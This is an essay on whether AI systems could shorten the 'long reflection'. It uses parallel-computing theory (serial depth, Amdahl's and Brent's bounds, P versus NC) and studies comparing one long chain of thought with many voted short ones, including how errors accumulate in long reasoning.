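# Serial depth and parallel breadth in AI-accelerated moral deliberation

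## Long reflection and the proposal to compress it with AI

The long reflection is a proposed period in which people work out what is worth doing with the future. It would come after humanity has made itself safe from extinction and before it does anything on a cosmic scale that it cannot undo. Toby Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some equally permanent ruin). In early versions of the proposal, the period lasted centuries or millennia. More recently, several writers have suggested that AI systems could do the same thinking in a few years, or even weeks. Whether they could depends on how much of moral reasoning many minds can do at the same time, and how much has to be done in order because each step builds on the one before.

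### Ord's proposal

Ord puts safety first because he thinks the danger is large, estimating a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. His strategy starts with "existential security", a condition in which the risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a forum post made up mostly of quotations from the book, explains why the risk must stay low: even a small yearly risk, if it never falls, makes catastrophe close to certain given enough time. The Long Reflection comes next, and humanity sets about achieving its potential only after that. In the central passages, reproduced in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord describes the aim of the reflection as a final answer to which kind of future is best for humanity, and guesses that "centuries (or more)" would be worth spending on it before any major irreversible change.

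Other estimates are much longer. The *Long reflection* entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists estimates of perhaps tens of thousands of years (Hilary Greaves and colleagues, 2019), thousands or millions of years (Wei Dai, 2019), and perhaps a million years (the philosopher William MacAskill, 2018).

Ord's guess is about how much time would be worth spending. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill pictured something like ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, which he considered almost nothing because humanity may last for billions of years. The numbers are therefore based mostly on how short a delay looks beside a very long future. They are not estimates of how much thinking the questions need, or of how much of that thinking has to happen in sequence.

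Critics doubt that the phases can be separated so neatly. According to the EA Forum Wiki's summary, Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson argue that making humanity safe would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and cognitive enhancement, the same decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. A much shorter reflection would weaken both objections, because it might finish before the irreversible decisions had to be made and would not require a long freeze on progress.

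### The case for compression

The compression claim is about AI systems built on language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and each part of this "chain of thought" can use what came earlier. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and deciding what to do next based on what just happened.

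MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that such systems will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. Much of their argument concerns how many copies of a model could be run. On the trends they describe, the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the possible number of copies grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year.

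The other part concerns what research has to wait for. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that fields that advance by pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, should speed up most. Particle physics and drug development should speed up less, because someone has to build the apparatus or wait for the patients. They do not list philosophy among the fast fields, but it seems to belong there, since an argument about the value of future generations does not need a laboratory. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that AI could match or beat people at reasoning through complex questions of philosophy and ethics.

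*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay on the blog of the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog, applies the argument to Ord's proposal, suggesting that AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. It argues that reflection is needed because people might have taken slavery with them had they settled other stars a few hundred years ago, and might take factory farming if they went today. The shortest timescale comes from Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), which reports in a footnote that people were seriously discussing a reflection lasting only weeks. Those discussions are unpublished, so there is no public argument to check. Aldred adds that elapsed time is probably a poor measure of the process if many very fast AIs do most of the thinking.

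Moral deliberation that needs few experiments may still not be fast, because other bottlenecks remain. A reader who replied to *For A Deep Reflection* pointed out that every step of reasoning may contain an error, so a serious mistake becomes more likely the more steps people take before checking their conclusions against the world. If each step has a 1 percent chance of error and nobody catches the errors, a chain of 100 steps has only about a 37 percent chance of being error-free. The reader's remedy is to try ideas in practice, in ethics as in other fields, but that would bring back the slow experiments. Moral philosophers also have no check as decisive as going through a mathematical proof line by line.

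The optimists can point to Nick Bostrom's speculation, quoted by MacAskill and Moorhouse, that philosophy has moved so slowly because the human brain is badly suited to it. If he is right, two and a half thousand years of unfinished argument are weak evidence that the subject itself needs a long time, because they may only show that the people doing it were slow and few in number.

People are also a bottleneck because they think at a fixed speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening to a population that is awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. They think a tenfold acceleration would feel roughly like this, since human brains and institutional timetables would not speed up along with everything else. If reflection counts only when people have followed the arguments and made up their own minds, those steps will stay at human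 pace however many machines are running. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest, among other things, an international agreement, at least a temporary one, not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that society can first deliberate with AI help.

### What would count as success

Ord says the reflection should find the true answers to moral questions, if they have true answers. Failing that, it should find the answers people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection or, if even ideal reflection leaves disputes, the best available conciliation between the remaining views. Someone who believes in moral truth could therefore accept a fast procedure that looked nothing like a human debate, as long as it got the answer right. For someone who doesn't, a compressed reflection succeeds if it reaches the conclusion the full-length one would have reached, though there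 may be more than one such conclusion if the order in which people meet the arguments affects what they conclude.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives an example of the second standard. In it, 50 percent of people would, after reflection, be totalists, who measure the value of a population by its total welfare. Another 30 percent would hold a person-affecting view, on which, roughly, what matters is how things go for particular people, and adding new happy people is no improvement in itself. The remaining 20 percent would hold a critical-level theory, on which an extra life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Under this standard, an AI should decide as a parliament with those shares of seats would. The AI would have to forecast the shares, because the reflection has not taken place.

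*For A Deep Reflection* argues that the case for reflection does not depend on the existence of moral truth. Someone can doubt that beauty is objective and still agree that careful thought helps in making the universe beautiful. This argument seems right, but it gives less support to any particular way of shortening the process, because a shortcut that satisfies someone who believes in moral truth may not satisfy a sceptic.

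### Faster thinking and more thinkers

"Doing the same thinking in less time" can mean two things, and planning a family holiday illustrates the difference. The planner has to phone twelve relatives to find out when each is free, then choose a date, then a town that suits the date, then a house in that town. Each call and each choice takes ten minutes.

The *work* is the total amount of thinking the task takes, summed over everyone involved, which here is fifteen steps, or two and a half hours. The *serial depth* is the length of the longest chain in which each step depends on the result of the one before, which here is four steps (a call, the date, the town and the house). *Parallel breadth* is the number of people working at the same time, and *serial speed* is the number of dependent steps one person completes per hour, which here is six. *Wall-clock time* is the time that passes until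 the job is done. One person alone takes 150 minutes. Twelve people sharing the calls take 40 minutes, and adding a thirteenth would not shorten this. If everyone worked twice as fast, one person would take 75 minutes and the group of twelve would take 20.

AI could shorten moral reflection by thinking faster or by working in parallel. Faster thinking shortens all of the work, including the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI systems can run much faster than human brains, and imagine one focusing on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. To fit even 1,000 lifetimes of 70 years into a decade, it would have to think about 7,000 times as fast as a person.

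Adding thinkers increases breadth, and AI could add them very quickly. MacAskill's ten billion people debating for 10,000 years would do 100 trillion person-years of work. Suppose the number of AI researchers of expert human ability started at 100,000, the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse use as an illustration, and grew 25-fold a year. In about six and a half years, there would be enough of them to do all that work in a single year at human speed. At fivefold growth, their conservative scenario, it would take about thirteen years. These are big extrapolations, and they overstate the benefit of breadth, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a hundredfold increase in research effort speeds research up only about thirtyfold.

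But those copies would not shorten the chain of steps that each depend on the one before. If such steps filled all 10,000 years of debate, only a 10,000-fold gain in serial speed would bring it down to a year. Nobody knows how long the chain is, but it is surely much shorter than the debate, because people sleep, raise children and repeat the same arguments every generation.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that computing power can also go toward a longer chain of thought for each AI instead of more AIs. At a fixed serial speed, this produces deeper reasoning but takes longer to finish.

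Serial speed raises fewer puzzles than breadth. A mind that runs a thousand times faster can, in principle, go through the same reflection in a thousandth of the time. Breadth is easier to add, since another copy needs only more of the same hardware, but it changes the reasoning by dividing it among many minds, none of which goes through all of it. This makes it harder to tell whether the result is as good.

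Much depends on how the many thinkers work together. Broadly, they can split the question, vote on it or discuss it. One such question is whether a future civilisation should fill distant galaxies with enormous numbers of barely happy minds. Totalism might favour this, while a critical-level theory might count it as a disaster.

To split the question, one agent could trace what totalism implies across many cases, another could do the same for critical-level theories, and a third could work on how to measure the welfare of a digital mind. Someone would then combine the results. This saves time to the extent that the agents can work without each other's results. To vote, a thousand copies would each think through the whole question separately and then count their verdicts. Voting can cancel out errors that differ from copy to copy, but copies of one model are likely to share many errors. In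 a discussion, the reasoners read one another's arguments and revise their views, so one can catch what another missed. But each round of replies has to wait for the previous one, so discussion brings back some of the serial depth that adding reasoners was supposed to avoid.

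## How much time parallel work can save

To analyze parallel computing, computer scientists usually draw a task as a graph, with a dot for each step and an arrow from one step to another whenever the second needs the first one's result. In the holiday example, arrows run from the twelve phone calls to the date, from the date to the town, and from the town to the house. The work, W, is the number of dots. The serial depth, D, is the number of dots on the longest path along the arrows. For the holiday, W is 15 and D is 4.

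The graph sets two lower limits on the time. If p people share the job, it takes at least as long as W/p steps, since they can complete at most p steps at once. It also takes at least as long as D steps, however many people share it.

### Amdahl's law

A rougher estimate needs no graph, only a guess at how much of the work is serial. Suppose one person would take one unit of time to do everything, a fraction s of the job has to happen one step at a time, and the rest divides evenly among p people. The group then takes s + (1 − s)/p, which makes it faster than one person by a factor of

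speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p).

As p grows, (1 − s)/p shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. If 5 percent of a job is serial, no number of helpers can make it more than 20 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967.

In the holiday example, three of the fifteen steps are serial (the date, the town and the house), so s is 0.2. With twelve people, the formula gives a speedup of 3.75, which matches the fall from 150 minutes to 40. With more people, the formula gives a speedup that rises towards 5, but the actual speedup stays at 3.75 because a thirteenth relative cannot take over half of somebody's phone call. Amdahl's law treats the parallel part as infinitely divisible, so it overestimates the speedup when steps cannot be split.

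The formula can also be used to estimate the serial share from a given speedup. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a hundredfold increase in research effort speeds research up about thirtyfold. If serial steps were the only reason the speedup fell short of a hundredfold, about 2.4 percent of research would be serial, and extra labour could never speed it up more than about 42-fold. But researchers also duplicate one another's work, so the serial share could well be smaller.

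John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Similarly, even if a million AI reasoners could not shorten moral reflection, they might examine many more positions in the same time, or check each step for the errors that build up in a long chain of reasoning.

### Brent's bound

With W and D both known, a better estimate is available. Sort the steps into layers, so that the first layer holds the steps that need nothing, and every other step goes one layer after the latest step it depends on. This gives exactly D layers. Steps in the same layer never depend on each other, so people can share them out freely. If a layer has w steps, p people finish it in w/p rounds, rounded up, which is never more than 1 + (w − 1)/p. Adding this up over all D layers gives

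time ≤ D + (W − D)/p.

The mathematician Richard Brent published this bound in 1974. For five people planning the holiday, the bound is 4 + 11/5 = 6.2 steps, or 62 minutes. They would actually need 60 minutes, for three rounds of calls followed by the three choices. No schedule can be shorter than either D or W/p, so Brent's bound is always less than twice the best possible time.

The same bound holds if nobody draws the graph in advance and each free person picks up any step whose inputs are ready. This matters for philosophy, where people often don't know the next question until they have answered the last one. But the bound assumes that all steps take equally long and that passing on results takes no time. The second assumption is optimistic, since anyone who joins a philosophical argument partway through has to read what came before.

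As an example, a reflection might need 10,000 reasoner-years of work, with a longest chain of 100 years. Brent's bound gives the following times, first for reasoners who think at human speed and then for reasoners who think 1,000 times as fast.

| Reasoners | Time at human speed | Time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 199 years | 73 days |
| 1,000 | 110 years | 40 days |
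| 1,000,000 | 100 years | 37 days |

A million reasoners at human speed need 100 years and about four days. If each of them thinks 1,000 times as fast, they need a little over five weeks. Most of the million are idle in both cases, because the task has on average only W/D = 100 steps available at a time. The first hundred reasoners therefore account for most of the time saved by working in parallel, and going from a thousand to a million cuts the time by only about a tenth. One fast reasoner working alone would finish in ten years, sooner than a million at human speed.

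### How fast one AI chain runs

Whether 1,000 times human speed is realistic depends on how quickly a model writes its chain of thought. Published figures for this speed are surprisingly poor. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written preprints on open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three-quarters of an English word.

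That is between 93 and 1,850 tokens a second over three hours. People speak at about 150 words a minute. If a person's deliberate reasoning runs at about that pace, the model is 28 to 560 times as fast. It can also run day and night. In 24 hours it would do as much reasoning as a person does in 670 to 13,300 hours, or four months to nearly seven years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. A chain of 100 working years would take it between two weeks and ten months. The thousandfold speed in the table falls inside this range.

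The top of the range is probably too high, because ChatGPT Pro may run several lines of reasoning at once, and some of those tokens would then come from parallel work rather than one long chain. The low end is a safer estimate, but it could include parallel work too.

A bigger problem is that the comparison assumes a word in a model's chain of thought advances an argument as much as a word in a person's head. Models repeat themselves and redo calculations, which would make their words worth less. On the other hand, much of what a philosopher does in an hour of thinking never turns into words, and some of that hour is idle. The comparison also assumes that the chain never has to wait for anyone and that a model can keep reasoning well for the equivalent of a century. Three hours of successful mathematics is only weak evidence that it can.

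### Questions that seem to need a long chain

So far D has been the longest path through one way of doing a task, but another way may have a much shorter one. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) illustrates this with multiplication. Someone multiplying 1,024 numbers can multiply the first two, multiply the result by the third, and so on, in a chain of 1,023 steps. A group can instead pair up the numbers, multiply all the pairs at once, and repeat with the results, finishing in ten rounds. The total work is the same, but the second method has about a hundredth of the depth.

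How much time parallel work can save on a question therefore depends on the smallest depth that any method can reach with a reasonable number of processors. Computer scientists measure how the required time and number of processors grow with the size of the input, n. The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of n. For an input of a million items, the logarithm (in base 2) is about 20, so a method that takes time equal to its square needs about 400 steps. A related class, TC, is defined by circuits that also have components for computing a majority vote. When all polylogarithmic depths are included, NC and TC contain the same problems,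 because ordinary components can compute a majority while adding only a little depth.

Every problem in NC is also in P. Most researchers believe that some problems in P are inherently serial, and so not in NC, but nobody has proved this. The best candidates are the P-complete problems, because if even one of them had a fast parallel method, every problem in P would have one.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the final output of a given network of logic gates, each of which takes one or two yes-or-no signals and puts out another. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order, because each gate needs the outputs of earlier ones, and nobody knows how to skip ahead in general. Another example is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row of black and white cells takes its next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight simple rules cover every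 case, but the only known way to find a late row is, roughly, to work through the rows before it.

But a serial-looking method is not good evidence that the problem itself is serial. Suppose an office has n people and n jobs, each person can do only some of the jobs, and the manager wants to know whether everyone can be given a different one. The textbook methods fill jobs one at a time and rearrange earlier assignments to make room. Limaye and Husfeldt call this process inherently sequential, since each rearrangement depends on the choices made before it. Researchers nevertheless found fast parallel methods that use random numbers. László Lovász published the first in 1979. It makes a table of people and jobs, with a random number wherever a person can do a job and zero everywhere else, and computes the table's determinant. The determinant is almost certain to be nonzero if a full assignment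 exists and is always zero if none does.

In June 2026, five computer scientists showed that bipartite matching can be solved quickly in parallel without randomness. According to Aaronson's *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, this settled a central question in the field that had been open since the 1980s. The problem doesn't need a long chain of dependent steps, though someone who had seen only the textbook methods would have concluded that it did.

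Small changes in a problem can also determine whether it is P-complete or in NC. In the comments on Aaronson's post, readers discussed maximum flow, the problem of finding how much can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacities. The problem is P-complete when the capacities are written in binary, but it is in NC when they are written as tally marks, so that a capacity of 1,000 takes up 1,000 marks. The pipes are the same in both versions, but tally marks make the input much longer, and the method is allowed many more processors for a longer input.

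### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to AI. They hypothesize that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting how physical systems change, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, and they assume, as most of the field does, that some problems in P are inherently serial.

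Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence for some problems than for others that a problem has to be solved in serial steps. Some versions of predicting cellular automata (such as Rule 110) and colliding particles are P-complete or involve systems that can imitate any computation, so the evidence there is about as strong as it can be without a proof that P and NC differ. For sequential decisions, they prove a theorem about some specially constructed problems. The evidence for mathematical question answering is weaker. It is mainly an analogy between a school word problem, in which one sum feeds into the next, and a circuit of arithmetic operations, though they also cite experiments in which one longer chain of thought beat a majority vote among several shorter ones.

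The theory helps explain why chains of thought are useful. When a language model answers immediately, its input passes through a fixed number of layers, whatever the question. Writing out its reasoning first lets the model feed each result into the next pass, so its serial depth can grow.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst cases, and that a parallel method might handle most cases in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and parallel methods can sometimes find one where an exact answer would need a long chain of steps. But in the decision problems Liu and colleagues construct, even acting approximately optimally is inherently serial.

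They also exclude problems harder than those in P, for which the amount of computation matters more than its order. A hard Sudoku, in which every blank depends on the others, is therefore a strange choice for their opening example of a problem that no algorithm can shortcut. Sudoku generalized to grids of any size is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P equals NP, it is one of the problems they exclude. With enough processors, someone could try all the ways of filling in the grid at once.

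### Buying depth with breadth

A parallel machine can shorten any computation by trying all the possibilities at once. Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa proved in 1985 that if a standard sequential computer (a Turing machine) takes T steps, a parallel machine can do the same computation in about √T steps. A million-step computation would take roughly a thousand. *Are Parallel Machines Always Faster Than Sequential Machines?* (Mak, 1993) describes their theorem and extends related speedups to other kinds of machine.

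One way to get a saving like this is to cut the chain into blocks and work on them all at once, before anyone knows what will be in memory at the start of each. For example, a 100-step chain that keeps ten yes-or-no facts in memory can be cut into ten blocks of ten steps. The facts can take 1,024 combinations, so for each block, 1,024 processors can each start from a different combination and compute the one the block would end with. That takes ten steps. Looking up the result of the first block, using it to find the right entry for the second, and so on takes another ten, so the whole job takes 20 steps instead of 100.

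The problem is the number of processors. For a million-step chain cut into blocks of 1,000 steps, with 1,000 yes-or-no facts in memory, each block would have about 10³⁰¹ possible starting points, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. In *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits*, Williams notes that the 1985 speedups need an exponential number of processors, and shows that a polynomial number can reduce T steps to about T/log T. For a million steps, that is roughly a twentyfold saving, ignoring constant factors, and the number of processors can still be enormous.

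These results explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. Mak (1995), in *The power of parallel time*, concludes that no computable function is "inherently not parallelizable", while Liu and colleagues write about inherently serial problems. Both can be right because they use different standards for parallelizability. Mak accepts any speedup that keeps growing with the length of the computation, however many processors that takes. Liu and colleagues require the depth to fall to a power of the logarithm, with only polynomially many processors.

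A modest version of the trick might be practical for moral reflection. Suppose the 100-year chain consists of 20 five-year stages, and each stage ends in one yes-or-no finding that decides what the next stage should examine. A civilisation with 1,048,575 reasoners could run every stage at once for every possible sequence of earlier findings, then after five years pick out the sequence that turned out to be correct. Only 20 of those reasoners would have done useful work. The total work would rise from 100 reasoner-years to more than five million, but that might be worthwhile to save 95 years if copies take few resources to run.

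Preparing for every possible finding in advance quickly stops working as the findings get richer. If each stage passed on ten yes-or-no findings instead of one, about a million reasoners would cover only three stages. Adding more copies helps little, because each doubling covers just one more yes-or-no finding. At the 25-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, a year of growth adds fewer than five. Philosophers also usually pass on a distinction or a new objection rather than a bare yes or no, and someone would have to think of it before anyone could prepare for it.

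### Whether 2026 settled P versus NC

AI systems resolved so many open problems in 2026 that the belief that some problems are inherently serial needs a fresh check. It still appears to be neither proved nor refuted. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's October list of OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science (Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*) has no title about P versus NC. The new matching algorithm moved one problem into NC, but whether P equals NC does not depend on that result.

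The nearest thing to a breakthrough came in November, when Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that concerns polynomials built up by addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also by Fortnow, calls it the field's most important result of the year so far, but adds that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include P and NC. The post also mentions an older result that any reasonably small circuit for the polynomials in VP can be rebuilt with a depth of about the square of the logarithm of n, so long chains of steps can always be shortened in the algebraic setting. Nobody has found a similar method for ordinary computation, and one that worked for all of P would essentially show that P equals NC.

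A proof in the other direction would have to rule out every fast parallel method, including ones nobody has thought of. Fortnow describes the same difficulty for P versus NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He compares pointing language models at the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon, because he thinks there is too much to do on the way. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months or days, and that other problems that once looked hopeless were solved after centuries. Fortnow pictures AI as adding more thinkers, while his reader pictures it as adding more centuries of work, and the same question arises for the long reflection.

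### The missing graph for moral thinking

Nobody has written down the dependency graph of a moral question, and even a small attempt can produce loops. One example is the question of whether to fill distant galaxies with barely happy minds. Which theory of population is right seems to depend on what makes a digital mind's life go well. But the account of welfare can also depend on the theory of population, because a philosopher who finds that a theory has a horrible implication may go back and change that account. Brent's bound needs a graph without loops. One can unroll the loop into successive rounds of revision, each of which adds to the depth, but no one knows how many rounds it would take.

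The complexity classes are even harder to apply, because they describe how the difficulty of a family of problems grows as the inputs get larger. "Is totalism true?" is a single question, with no input size to vary. Someone could define a family, for instance by asking what a set of n moral rules implies when the rules refer to one another, and some such families might well be P-complete. But that result would apply only to drawing conclusions from rules. Much of moral philosophy consists of deciding which rules to accept, and the theorems barely apply to that.

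We also can't infer D from history. Moral progress has often taken centuries, and perhaps some of that time was spent on chains of insights that each needed the last. But those centuries show only how long one method took, in which people argued and left books for later generations. The matching problem shows why we shouldn't judge a question by the first method anyone used on it.

Amdahl's and Brent's results are more useful here, because they don't depend on any unproved conjecture and apply to any division of labour, including one among philosophers. We can use them to replace a vague optimism about billions of AI thinkers with a claim about the total work and the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Anyone who expects a million copies working at human speed to finish a century of reflection in a year has to believe either that the longest chain in that reflection takes at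 most a year, or that the copies can find a method whose longest chain does.

Researchers could roughly estimate W/D for a given method by having groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 AI reasoners use it on the same moral question and seeing at what size extra members stop saving time. Someone would still have to judge whether the larger groups' answers were as good.

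## One long chain of thought against many short ones

Researchers can compare depth with breadth directly by letting a language model use its tokens on either one long chain of thought or many short chains that run separately. With many chains, they also have to settle on one answer, usually by taking the most common one or having a checker choose among the chains.

### A puzzle that rewards length

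*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) presents a puzzle in which the length of a chain of thought matters far more than the number of chains. The puzzle is a network of points and lines, split into two separate, identical halves. The starting point is in one half, and each half contains one possible destination. The model receives the lines in random order, with random labels on the points, and has to identify which destination the starting point leads to. Guessing is right half the time.

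In the simplest version, each half is a single path of L points, and a solver following it point by point needs L − 1 lookups to reach the end. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that a solver who makes at most (L − 2)/2 lookups does no better than a coin toss. With so few lookups, the solver always misses some stretch at the same place on both paths, so it can't tell which far end belongs to which path. On paths of 100 points, 99 lookups always give the answer, but a solver limited to 49 can only guess. Voting among such solvers therefore gains almost nothing.

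The main theorem covers networks of any shape. One chain of thought can solve every such puzzle if its length can grow polynomially with the number of points. If the chains have constant length, a majority vote among polynomially many of them does barely better than chance on the hardest puzzles. The proof treats the model as a circuit. A constant-length chain stacks a constant number of copies of the model's layers, and the vote adds one more layer, so the total depth stays constant. The proof assumes that constant-depth circuits of reasonable size can't solve the puzzle, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

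The theorem compares two extremes, so they also studied "bridge graphs", where the difference in length is small. A bridge graph is a row of d stages, and in each stage a short path of l steps and a long path of 2l steps both lead to the next junction. The shortest route takes ld steps, but nothing at a junction shows which path is short. Even an explorer who never turns back picks the short path only half the time, so an average trip takes 1.5ld steps. Finishing much sooner requires picking the short path at well over half the junctions, which becomes exponentially unlikely as d grows. A chain slightly longer than 2ld steps almost always succeeds when there are many stages. A majority vote among chains slightly shorter than 1.5ld steps needs exponentially many chains just to be right two-thirds of the time. A chain about a third longer can therefore be more reliable than a vote among an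 enormous number of shorter ones.

Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained small models on bridge graphs with dead ends added. Some models learned from examples showing only the shortest route, and others from examples showing a whole search, including wrong turns. On five-stage graphs, the search-trained model always found a valid path, and the shortest-route model never did. The shortest-route model seemed to guess at each junction, which would succeed about once in 768 tries. On three-stage graphs, running many chains from that model improved the chance of success only as much as independent guesses would. If the same held on five-stage graphs, a 95 percent chance of at least one success would take about 2,300 chains, plus a checker to recognize the valid path.

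They saw a similar pattern in three existing open models with 32 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed near chance until the chain of thought reached about a thousand tokens, many of which the models used to describe their approach. Majority voting started to help only after that point.

This is strong evidence about isolated chains, but the puzzle doesn't need a long chain if the solvers can share their results. Each solver could take one point and note which points lie two steps away. They could then combine their notes to find the points four steps away, then eight, and cover a path of 1,000 points in about ten rounds. So the result counts against voting, but much less against splitting a question among solvers or having them discuss it.

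### Voting with the same number of tokens

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested voting on an even simpler task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model sees one or more of the words and adds their numbers to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, only repeating these steps without a mistake.

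One experiment tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, with and without a written chain of thought. Without one, the model answered each turn many times, until it had used about as many tokens as the chain of thought took. Taking the most common of these answers improved accuracy slightly, but the chain of thought did far better.

Results from one small model doing sums are weak evidence on their own. But they match the results from the bridge graphs, and the theory didn't guarantee them, since a model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in one pass.

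### Where many attempts do well

Sinha and colleagues note that voting has been highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning. A newer study, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested five inexpensive models and found gains from parallel attempts in both mathematics and programming. In programming, the models wrote two programs per question and kept the one that passed more of the question's example tests. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 percentage points, correcting 31 wrong answers without losing any correct ones. In mathematics, writing three answers and choosing one added 4 points. Having a model criticize and revise its own answer added 0.8 points in mathematics and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points in programming, though the researchers could test this on only two of the models.

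These results don't conflict with those from the bridge graphs, because each attempt could use up to 131,072 tokens. Yang and colleagues compared several long chains with one long chain, while Mirtaheri and colleagues compared long chains with short ones. Together, the studies suggest that extra chains help once each chain is long enough to have a real chance of reaching the answer.

The gains also depend on a good way to choose among the answers. With three programs per question, at least one was correct in 457 of 500 cases. Choosing by the example tests gave 453 correct submissions, but letting the model choose gave only 376. Much of that loss came from judgments that returned no usable choice, and keeping the first program in those cases recovered 61 correct submissions. Moral questions don't come with example tests, so a group of moral reasoners would have to rely on judging and voting,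 which are weaker methods.

Both methods also stop helping at some point. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, ran up to 128 chains per question and found that most questions reached their best accuracy with far fewer. On some questions, adding votes lowered accuracy. If a model reaches the right answer in 30 percent of its chains and the same wrong answer in 50 percent, a single chain is right 30 percent of the time, but a vote over many chains almost never is.

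Models that repeatedly revise their own answers tend to get stuck. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, had models try to improve their earlier answers over many rounds on mathematics problems and games. In 53.8 percent of runs, the model settled within the first four rounds on a set of answers that it rarely left afterwards. Switching at random between three different models reduced this share by 21 percentage points. The mixed runs also solved problems that 60 independent attempts had missed, even though two of the three models were weaker than the main one. But mixing also made the runs more likely to abandon correct answers. If moral reflection behaves similarly, a single model reviewing its own conclusions for a simulated century might spend most of that time restating them.

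*SWE-Lego* (2026) found that extra turns did little for programming agents after about 140, because the agent was usually stuck by then. It recommends switching to parallel attempts with a checker. *UniT* (2026) reports that four successive versions of an image, each correcting the last, could match ten independent ones. The ten would still finish sooner, since they can all be generated at once.

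### How errors build up

The accuracy of each step determines how quickly uncorrected errors spoil a long chain. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, a chain of 1,000 steps has about a 37 percent chance of being error-free, roughly the same as a chain of 100 steps at 99 percent. If each step is right with probability p, the longest chain with an even chance of being error-free has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

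| Accuracy per step | Steps at which the chance of no error falls to half |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold allows a chain ten times as long, so a gain that looks tiny on a short test can make a much longer chain possible. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, could carry out 2,176 steps of their adding task in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy. If errors are independent, that is about one error in 10,000 steps. A chain of 100 working years, at one step an hour, would have 200,000 steps. An even chance of finishing it without an error would require an error rate below about one in 290,000 steps.

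The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because reasoners notice some of their mistakes and many mistakes don't affect the conclusion. But it also assumes a constant error rate, and Sinha and colleagues found that the rate can rise. They inserted false totals into the record of a model's earlier answers, then measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. The more false totals there were, the more new mistakes the model made. They call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models showed it too. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so errors in the text make further errors more likely.

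Models trained to think before answering did much better. The Qwen3 thinking models kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without looking back at those answers. Deleting old turns from the record also helped other models. But both remedies suit a task in which only the current total matters. In moral reflection, later steps are supposed to use earlier conclusions, so a reasoner can't guard against earlier errors by ignoring those conclusions.

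### When more thinking makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can lower accuracy even without a long series of dependent steps. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked cases in which further reasoning flipped an answer, and reports that the benefit of each extra token shrinks and can turn negative. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. However, those tasks had to be designed to produce this effect, and accuracy on standard arithmetic stayed high.

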